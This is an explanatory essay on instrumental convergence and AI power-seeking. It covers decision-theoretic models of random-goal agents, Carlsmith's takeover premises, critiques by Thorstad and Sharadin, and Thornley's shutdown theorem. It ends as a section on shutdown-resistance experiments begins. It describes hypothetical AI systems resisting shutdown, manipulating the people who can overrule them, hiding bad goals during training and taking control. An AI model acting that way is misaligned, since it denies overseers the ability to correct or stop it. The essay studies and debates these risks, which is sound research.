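The other bias is towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take that day's prize or wait. Taking a prize ends the game, and Sia must take the last one if it gets that far. If the values of the prizes are independent and come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best one with probability 1/10, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10. Gallow finds this kind of bias both in agents that choose a whole plan and stick to it and in agents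 that predict their own later choices and plan around them.

The same bias towards having more choices can lead Sia to risk its life rather than protect it. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives and another round remains, it faces the same choice again. With only one round, Sia is equally likely to choose either option. If there can be two rounds, and the five ways the game can end have independent values from the same normal distribution, Sia plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, because surviving it gives Sia another choice.

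The example assumes that Sia's death is as likely as any other outcome to be the one it likes best. But a chess robot that wins the same number of games in every outcome where it survives, and none if it is destroyed, would always take the safe option.

### Whole plans and first moves

Gallow extends the even-odds result to decisions with several steps by treating each complete plan as a single act. A reader of the draft objected that even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, nearly all the best plans could begin with the same move, such as improving its technology. Testing instrumental convergence therefore requires finding how likely Sia is to make that first move, rather than comparing whole plans.

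Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects. If an early move leads to more choices, more plans begin with it, which makes Sia more likely to make it. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to choose them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that one can describe a situation with no chance events and the same number of choices either way, in which better technology only makes each later action more effective.

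A small example shows what they disagree about. Sia has three steps, and on each it can turn a dial one notch up or down. On the first step it can instead fit a bigger motor, after which each turn moves the dial ten notches. There are eight sequences of moves without the motor and four with it, so if each sequence has its own independent value, Sia fits the motor with probability 1/3. But if we know that Sia wants the dial either as high as possible or as low as possible, we know it will fit the motor even if we don't know which it wants, because it can move the dial 20 notches in the right direction with the motor and only three without it.

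Better technology is reliably useful in this example only if Sia values similar results similarly. Gallow's third assumption excludes this, because it means we can't infer anything about how much Sia likes the dial at 20 from how much it likes the dial at 19. Several readers criticised the assumption for this reason, and one suggested a distribution in which similar worlds tend to have similar values. They have a good point about goals that concern quantities, such as games won or money earned. Most of Omohundro's examples depend on a goal of this kind, which an agent is very unlikely to have under Gallow's assumption.

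### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney does not assume independence. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The lotteries available to an agent at a point in the tree show what it can still bring about from there.

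For an agent with random goals, Tarsney assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Suppose we have some way of ranking positions in a tree, for example by how much power they give the agent. Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for such a ranking, based on choices between two positions:

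- It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- It is strictly convergent if a random agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- It is absolutely convergent if a random agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

In each case this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets the three assumptions.

### Four notions of power

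Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He compares four ways to make this idea precise. Two of them use relabelled copies of a set of lotteries, made by swapping outcomes throughout the set, much as Turner and colleagues swap states.

| Notion | A position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
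| Interiority | the other's lotteries all lie inside its own set, away from the edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it offers all the lotteries in a relabelled copy of the other's set and at least one more | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of the other's set lies inside its own set, away from the edge | Strict |

In the proof for inclusion, the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does and at least one more, so no agent strictly prefers the weaker one. Because the agent can mix strategies at random, the weaker position's lotteries form a convex set, a shape without dents. A geometrical theorem then guarantees that some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in that set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so the probability of drawing one of them is above zero. Agents with these goals choose the stronger position.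 For example, suppose one position guarantees an apple and the other offers a choice of an apple or a banana. If ties between the fruits have probability zero, half of random agents prefer the banana and choose the second position. The other half are indifferent between the positions and choose at random, so agents choose the second position 75 per cent of the time.

Interiority is a stricter condition, which requires every lottery available in the weaker position to lie in the interior of the stronger position's set. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can then improve on any of those lotteries by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it chooses the stronger position. Suppose its best lottery in the weaker position gives a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, a 30 per cent chance of one worth 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth 0. The expected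 utility is 0.65, and moving one percentage point from the worst outcome to the best raises it to 0.66.

Such an agent will also take a risk to reach a stronger position. Suppose that position is worth 0.75 to the agent, but the attempt has a probability $p$ of leading to an outcome worth 0. The agent tries if $(1-p)\times 0.75>0.65$, so $p$ must be below about 13 per cent.

Permuted inclusion lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but the result is weaker. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in this sense. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers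 the second to the first. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely.

With permuted interiority, the extra power does make a difference. Some agents are indifferent between the weaker position and its relabelled copy. They strictly prefer the stronger position, because it lets them improve on anything in the copy. Some agents that slightly prefer the weaker position to its copy also strictly prefer the stronger position, and because of them, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to prefer the stronger position than the weaker one.

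### Survival, information and resources

A destroyed agent has no choices, so only one lottery over outcomes remains. Tarsney suggests that, with a little idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival would then give the agent more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority too.

Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries either, because the agent can ignore it. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain was 60 per cent and the walker's best choice was to take the umbrella, for a utility of 5. With a free and perfect forecast, the walker can take the umbrella only when it will rain, which raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Money, energy and computing power might also expand an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this requires more idealisation.

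Gallow had already objected that results of this kind are too easy to get. If power means being able to achieve more without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are useful, and that kind of usefulness does not imply that superintelligent machines will acquire either. Having more options can also have drawbacks, since considering them takes time and other people may resent an agent that has more than they do.

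Tarsney replies that a result about an ideal case can still be informative, as the theorem on free information is, even though information is almost never free. But he accepts that real choices will rarely if ever meet the conditions for inclusion or interiority. For example, a chess robot that spends an afternoon earning money gives up the games it could have played that afternoon, so earning the money doesn't simply add to its options.

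### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that, on his assumptions, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent must choose between two positions. The first lets it remove an outcome of its choice and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

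An agent that gives one outcome utility 0 and the other three utility 1 has an expected utility of 1 if it removes the bad outcome. If it instead raises the probability of a good one, its expected utility is 5/6, because the bad outcome still has a probability of 1/6. An agent that gives one outcome utility 1 and the other three utility 0 has an expected utility of 1/3 if it removes a bad outcome and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the good one.

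Between these extremes, suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0, and the others $x$ and $y$. Removing the worst outcome gives $(1+x+y)/3$ and promoting the best gives $(3+x+y)/6$. Removing is therefore better exactly when $x+y>1$, that is, when the two middle outcomes average more than 1/2. Tarsney's assumptions don't determine how often this is true. They allow nearly all agents to be easy to please, or nearly all to be hard to please, so whichever position a ranking puts first, the other is more popular under some permitted distribution.

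### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks that this limitation matters less for agents that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Easy and hard agents would both want it, because each could choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. If it can bring about any outcome with a probability of 99 per cent, it can get an expected utility of at least 0.99.

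As with the chess robot's plug, whether an agent would try to get such power depends on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent that expects 0.2 from leaving things as they are would try with a 30 per cent chance of success, but an agent that expects 0.95 would not try even with a 90 per cent chance.

Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about AI agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If future agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't get close to such power and trying is risky, convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do. Even a successful attempt can rule out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

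### Destruction and doing nothing

Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how they describe outcomes. Tarsney's argument about survival requires that a surviving agent can, by doing nothing, get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. In a grand world decision it can't, because a history in which Sia was destroyed differs from one in which it survived and sat idle, and Sia may care about the difference. No two acts in a grand world decision lead to the same world, so one act's lotteries can never include another's. Absolute power is also impossible, because once Sia has sought power, it can't bring about a history in which it never did.

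Suppose Sia can either be destroyed or survive and then do nothing, play chess or paint, and its values for the outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. If being destroyed and doing nothing lead to the same outcome, there are three outcomes. Playing chess or painting is best with probability 2/3, and Sia then chooses to survive. Otherwise, Sia is indifferent between destruction and survival and chooses at random, so its overall probability of survival is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. If destruction is a separate outcome, there are four outcomes, and Sia survives with probability 3/4. Although the two probabilities are fairly close, Sia strictly prefers destruction a quarter of the time in the second case and never in the first.

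Even on Gallow's assumptions, then, Sia will probably choose survival if survival leaves it with several choices and destruction leaves it with none. The odds are even when Sia has no later choices either way, and the Russian roulette case shows that Sia can be biased towards danger when the further choices come after a risk.

Which description is better depends on the agent's goal. A robot that cares only about its own chess wins gets none whether it is destroyed or sits idle, so Tarsney's idealisation fits it well. The idealisation fits less well if the robot values chess wins by any machine, because its owners might replace a destroyed robot but leave an idle one at the board. It also fails for an agent that wants to obey an order to shut down, since surviving and doing nothing would still be disobedience. Tarsney acknowledges that agents might have preferences about their own actions,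 including an aversion to seeking power. He thinks no goal would then be absolutely convergent, though power might still be strictly convergent if agents are as likely to be attracted to seeking it as averse to it.

### Random goals as a model of ignorance

Both philosophers use random goals to represent ignorance, and many critics doubt that ignorance gives us a distribution at all. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord, and the word "random" doesn't specify a method. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on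 a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Gallow's bias towards acts that leave less to chance has a similar problem. In the example above, Sia chose the act with a certain result about 37 per cent of the time. Suppose that act involves a train journey, and we now also distinguish worlds by whether the train was late, which has a probability of one half. The act then leads to either of two worlds, like the other two acts, and Sia's chance of choosing it falls to one third. This happens even though the acts and our knowledge of Sia are the same, because we described the worlds in more detail.

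When readers of the draft objected to the distribution, Gallow answered that it was the most natural one available and a charitable reading of Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect one goal rather than another. Gallow added that anyone who thinks random agents would seek power should say which distribution they have in mind. This is a fair answer to people who defend instrumental convergence by counting goals, but it is less effective against a reader who argued that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one produced by how developers actually train AI systems.

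AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a related objection to the claim that AI systems will probably learn to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. The essay argues against the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. The principle gives the right odds for the sides of a die only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. If we instead treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, we would expect it to come to rest on a corner quite often.

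The AI Optimists essay's main evidence is that training usually produces neural networks that do well on new data, as with the cat and dog photographs, although most networks that fit the training data would do badly. Researchers have deliberately trained some of these bad networks, which got nearly everything right in training but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids them even though they are often close to the good ones. The essay also questions whether a trained system has a separate place for a goal, which chance could fill in any way. On this view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, so one should predict its goals from the behaviour in its training data.

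Counting possible goals may still provide some evidence. One commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of nearly any reasonable space of goals, and compared this to a growing mole, which may be harmless but is a good reason to see a doctor. The author agreed that counting gives some evidence, but said this evidence gets weaker the less the count reflects how developers train real systems. For example, only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced mice with legs.

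These objections don't affect all of Tarsney's results equally. The two permuted notions of power rely on swapping utilities between outcomes, so they depend on how we divide the outcomes, as Turner's theorems do. The proof for interiority needs only an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. The proof for inclusion doesn't use swaps either, and no agent strictly prefers a position that offers less by inclusion. For these two notions, the doubtful claim is that real choices ever meet the conditions, as with the assumption that doing nothing is equivalent to destruction. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of future AI agents will be anything like random.

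*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the dispute by not using a distribution over goals. It accepts that Gallow found no bias towards survival, and relies instead on the point that an early shutdown sets back any goal that takes time to achieve, however rare such goals are. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that nobody can establish a dangerous tendency to seek power without substantial assumptions about what AI agents are like and what they want. Omohundro made such an assumption about the chess robot when he gave it a utility function that counts future wins. For a trained system, the assumption would have to come from evidence about the goals that training produces.

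## From a tendency to a danger for humanity

A robot that stops people from unplugging it and buys a second computer is a nuisance to its owners, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The conclusion that such machines could permanently take control of the world from people requires further premises about who will build them, how wrong their goals will be and whether anyone can stop them. Carlsmith (2021) set out these premises one by one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and gave them rough probabilities.

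He focused on power-seeking because it makes a failure much harder to correct. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to correct it, and might outwit them. Nuclear contamination is also difficult to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. This model is good enough to predict what they could do with more power over people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lacks the third property because its model covers only the board.

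His argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
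5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The first three multiply to about 21 per cent. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent, which implies roughly 24 per cent for the last three together. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He called his estimates unstable, and noted that AI systems could cause this kind of catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

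The second premise could fail if companies don't need agents. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with separate programs. One would propose plans, and others would predict earnings or check that the plans are legal. People could do some of the checking, but he expects pressure to replace them as the programs get faster. The programs could also form a planning agent together, even if no single program is one.

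For the third premise, Carlsmith distinguishes a system that wouldn't seek power in any physically possible situation from one that won't seek it in the situations it actually meets. He expects the first to be very difficult to build but is much less sure that the second is, and the second is what matters in practice. He also distinguishes power-seeking from other bad behaviour. A system that controls an electricity grid might wrongly cut off one of two towns during storms. This could do serious harm, but the system would threaten humanity only if it also did something like resist the engineers who try to take back control.

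Carlsmith expects wrong goals and power-seeking to go together by default. If a system plans for the wrong goal and can see that power would help achieve it, its plans will probably include getting power. He accepts that training might produce a system that never considers such plans, but he thinks this may be hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is able to notice.

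The fourth and fifth premises depend partly on how people respond. Companies under competitive pressure may use a system they don't fully trust, and a system may behave well for a long time because seeking power openly is still too risky. People can learn from early failures and correct them, but they will have less time if AI capabilities rise quickly. Even with enough time, careful companies may fall behind if safety is expensive.

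The last premise is also open to dispute, since the systems that took over might create a good future. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would lead them to do so. A program designed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that some philosophers would still reject the premise, for example because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous.

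### From usefulness to world domination

Thorstad, who wrote that paper, thinks that Carlsmith's argument needs a stronger form of instrumental convergence than its defenders have established. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some of these things.
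- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third, as his comparison with bank robbery illustrates. Most people have a use for more money, but they also care about other people and the law.

Carlsmith had considered a similar objection, that most humans don't seem to seek much power. He answered that how much they seek depends on their circumstances. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have roughly equal abilities and live under laws, so taking power from others is difficult and risky. An AI system much more capable than its rivals would have fewer such reasons to hold back. Thorstad replies that most people also find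 the idea of ruling the world unappealing. If he is right, greater ability alone wouldn't make them try to rule it, and the same could be true of an AI system that cared about people.

Thorstad's third claim is stronger than Carlsmith's fourth premise in one respect, because it is about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, while Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. If companies ran 1,000 systems and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one would try would be $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. But a single system might fail, especially if the other 999 helped people to stop it. Copies of one model would also tend to share goals, so their chances wouldn't be independent.

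Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken it from the rest. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney therefore expects agents who disagree to be at least partly rivals for power, but he has not worked out when an agent with unknown goals would have a reason to disempower others. An agent that wants to keep its options open might also have a reason not to disempower people. Thorstad notes Gallow's argument that doing so could leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

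### How wrong a goal would have to be

Thorstad calls one common defence of the third claim the argument from misalignment. Its proponents claim that developers will soon deploy many AI systems whose goals differ from what people want, and that those systems will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that this treats every error in a goal as a large one. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone gives no reason to expect it to disempower humanity.

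He describes two kinds of error that would be large enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Suppose a system should count the loss of human control as 1,000 units of harm, and taking control would gain at most 100 units for its own project. With the right weight, it leaves people in control. If it counts the loss as only 50 units, it takes over because of underweighting. If it weighs the loss correctly but the value of its project has no upper limit, and control of the world would add a million units, it takes over because of swamping.

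Swamping shows why a small error isn't always safe. If the system valued each extra cup of green tea at a thousandth of a unit, one more cup for each of eight billion people would be worth eight million units. The system is harmless only if the total it can gain from tea stays small, or if ruling the world wouldn't get people to drink more tea.

*The Veto Variable* argues that even a goal of human welfare can give a system a reason to weaken human control. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but manipulating the few people who can overrule the system may serve it. Suppose 800 people out of eight billion have that authority, the system weights everyone's welfare equally and adds it up, and manipulating the 800 would destroy all their welfare but harm nobody else. The loss would be one ten-millionth of the total. If the expected gain from avoiding interference is larger, the goal favours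 manipulating them.

The result depends on the system seeing no value in correction. If it thinks its overseers might be right when they overrule it, it has a reason to leave them free to do so. By the paper's own account, the result identifies an incentive and does not predict what systems will do. The outcome also might not satisfy Carlsmith's sixth premise, since people could be alive and well but no longer in charge. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several senses of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

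### Whether training would produce such a goal

An AI system can end up with a badly wrong goal through reward misspecification, where developers reward something other than what they want. In one experiment, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, developers wanted a robot to put a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for how high the bottom of the red block was. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a more serious case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs.

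An agent can also learn the wrong goal when developers reward the right behaviour, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. A third agent learned to harvest wood where there were many trees, and it kept cutting as fast as it could in places where this destroyed the forest.

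Thorstad thinks these examples are poor evidence about more capable systems. Russell's machine follows its instruction without understanding what the person giving it would want, but language models usually understand this. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours and explained why this would be wrong. It also recognised that collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. He expects misgeneralisation to become less common as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

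He argues similarly in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either, because it recognises what the two situations have in common.

This is good evidence against the idea that a machine will misunderstand a simple request. It is weaker evidence about what a system will do if it understands the request but has a different goal. A system whose goal was to give people tumours, and which could predict that its developers would retrain it for admitting this, would give the same answer as GPT-4o. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment also found a gap between the outcomes that models said they preferred and those they worked harder for. That gap could make a model's good preferences less reliable, but it could also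 make its bad ones less dangerous.

Deception is one reason bad goals may be hard to detect. Another is that researchers still can't read most of what happens inside a large model. Carlsmith accepts that training will strongly discourage power-seeking that developers can see, and perhaps thoughts about it as well. But developers have to judge the system from its behaviour before it has a real opportunity to take power, and it may behave differently when it has one.

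Thorstad accepts that some errors will escape detection, but objects that nobody has shown they will be as large as the argument requires. Tarsney would probably require less to be shown, since he thinks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. He does not claim that the chance is 50 per cent, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, since it may not be hard to make the goals of AI systems safe.

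A 50 per cent chance of a tendency would imply a much smaller chance of catastrophe. Suppose one in ten agents with the tendency would try to disempower humanity, and one in five of those attempts would succeed. The chance of catastrophe would then be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Thorstad's objection is a reason to lower the one-in-ten figure, perhaps by a lot. But one would have to be very confident about these agents' goals to treat the risk as negligible, and Tarsney doubts that developers could be extremely confident before they first deploy such a system.

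### What it means to promote a goal

The claim that resources help with almost any goal needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that specifying this baseline removes most of the support for Bostrom's alarming conclusion. Bostrom suggests that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but the obvious baselines give strange results.

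Suppose an academic called Artie wants a permanent post, and we compare each thing Artie might do with the chance of success beforehand. There is an 88 per cent chance that Artie will publish regularly, which gives a 95 per cent chance of the post. There is a 10 per cent chance of publishing now and then, which gives 75 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance of never publishing, which gives 0.1 per cent. Artie's overall chance of the post is

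$$0.88\times0.95+0.10\times0.75+0.02\times0.001\approx 0.911.$$

Publishing now and then would lower this to 75 per cent, so by this standard it harms Artie's goal, even though it is far better than never publishing. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing now and then promotes Artie's goal compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

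The same is true of resources. Almost any agent would do better by seeking an extreme amount of them than by seeking none, but this is alarming only if it has no other options. Sharadin points out that nearly everyone has more reason to eat people than to eat poison, yet nobody fears their neighbours because of it. It would be alarming if almost any agent did better by seeking an extreme amount of resources than a moderate amount, but Sharadin thinks this is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

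Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. A world where the buyer has an extra dollar is no closer to one where the buyer has the gum, so this account doesn't support the dangerous claim either.

More resources always help with some goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most AI systems will have such goals. Even if they do, an agent that would benefit from having more resources may not benefit from trying to get them. Suppose an agent could calculate 100 trillion digits with moderate resources, or 1,000 trillion if it took over the world's computers. If the attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and failure leaves it with nothing, the agent would average only 50 trillion digits by trying, so it doesn't try.

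But if the agent's chance of success rises to 50 per cent, it can expect 500 trillion digits and does better by trying. Sharadin's argument is therefore less reassuring about very capable agents with open-ended goals than about agents in general. Evidence would answer both of Sharadin's objections if it showed that developers usually give AI systems open-ended goals and that seeking extreme resources would serve those goals better than the alternatives. Companies may well want AI systems with such goals, since a company can always use more profit.

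### Thornley's shutdown theorem

If people could always turn off a misbehaving system, its goals would matter much less. Thornley, who had criticised the claim that rational agents must maximise expected utility, asked in a 2024 paper whether developers could build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and is otherwise good at its work.

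His theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. He assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
- if it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one;
- it doesn't mind moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between;
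- it plans by predicting its own later choices and reasoning backwards from them;
- it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, but only about what happens afterwards.

The agent will therefore try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

For example, suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 4, and the shutdown button has a 0.3 probability of being pressed if the agent does nothing. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2. If the agent can lower the probability to 0.1 without giving anything up, the expected value rises to 9.4, so it does. If the agent instead values shutdown at 12, leaving the button alone is worth 10.6 and raising the probability to 0.9 is worth 11.8, so the agent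 does better by pressing the button itself.

The theorem doesn't require goals to be drawn at random, so it avoids many of the objections to counting goals. It also doesn't assume that the agent has a preference between every pair of outcomes, so it doesn't rule out Thornley's own solution, which is to build agents with no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one.

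### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts Thornley's theorem but denies that it shows how an agent would respond when people ask it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad uses this example to distinguish an unconditional preference from a preference given a command. The theorem describes unconditional preferences, but people who fear a catastrophe would first ask the system to stop.

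The request could change what the agent expects. Suppose the agent above, which values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, takes the request as evidence of a 1 per cent chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent prefers to shut down. Researchers have proposed building agents that are unsure what people want and treat people's instructions as evidence about it.

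Alternatively, the agent may care about respecting requests. It would then prefer a history in which it obeys to one in which it stops people from pressing the button, even if everything afterwards were the same, so Thornley's last assumption would be false. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to specifically dislike tampering with the button. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people had urgently told it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wouldn't eat him even though it often disobeys him, to show that an agent can disobey without being willing to do serious harm.

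This reply works for an agent that already cares about people or about what they ask for. If an agent doesn't care about human welfare, a warning that people will suffer doesn't lower the value it expects from carrying on. The warning may even make it act sooner, since it now knows that someone is likely to press the button. An agent that is certain its goal is correct, and certain it is pursuing that goal well, would also learn little from the warning. The disagreement over shutdown therefore depends, like the argument from misalignment, on how far an agent's goals would differ from ours.

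Thorstad narrows the problem further by considering only cases in which carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would severely set back many goals, including any that involve people. An agent might therefore resist a shutdown that interrupted its work but accept one that prevented a catastrophe.

### What a solution costs

Thorstad also argues that making agents indifferent to how long they run has a high price, which he calls a safety tax. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where moving onto a button made the game last longer. They wanted agents to be equally likely to end up with a game of each possible length. They measured this "neutrality" by

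$$-\sum_{l}P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the game has length $l$. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1, when each has a probability of one half. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The team also scored "usefulness" by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

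Thorstad objects that the second score does not show what the agents give up. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game, or press the button and collect two coins in a five-step game. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Both nevertheless have a perfect usefulness score. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, about half of what it could get. Cullen and colleagues knew that their score differed from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

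How much this matters outside a grid world depends on who decides how long the system runs. If people do, a neutral agent may lose little, because they can leave it on while it is useful. The loss is greater when the agent has to act to keep itself working, for example by recharging its battery. Whether the loss is worth accepting also depends on how great the danger is. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith's estimate might give up a good deal of performance for a reliable off switch. Thorstad thinks developers should first find out whether dangerous systems would resist a clear and urgent request to stop.

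### What would change their minds

Carlsmith would be very reassured if agents turned out not to be especially useful, or if developers could easily train them never to consider unintended ways of getting power. He lists his concepts of planning and strategic awareness among the most likely sources of error, because a system might loosely fit them and still not behave as he predicts. He also notes that most of the people he discusses this with already share his concern, which may have affected his judgement.

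Thorstad thinks the evidence lacks an example of a capable, broadly trained system that learns a goal bad enough to outweigh the loss of human control. On shutdown, he would want more than one study of one task. He would also want tests in which the system has clear instructions and good reasons to stop, and continuing would cause serious harm. Tarsney wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is low and the consequences of failure would be severe. To calculate this, researchers would first need a well-supported account of which goals AI systems are likely to have.

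## What AI systems have done in tests and in use

For years people could only debate Omohundro's argument, because no machine was capable enough to test it on. Researchers can now give a language-model agent a task and access to files and email, let it learn that someone is about to switch it off, and record what it does. Chin (2026) writes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that there was no evidence either way three years earlier, and that there is now a small body of it, nearly all from tests designed to provoke the behaviour.

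An agent that resists shutdown may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, the reasoning Omohundro described. Other possible explanations are that it values its own survival, has received conflicting instructions, or is treating the situation as a story or a puzzle. Testers can often tell these explanations apart by changing the instructions or the time of the shutdown and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

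### Shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), at the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. To get each new problem, a model had to run a short command. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would shut down its machine. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

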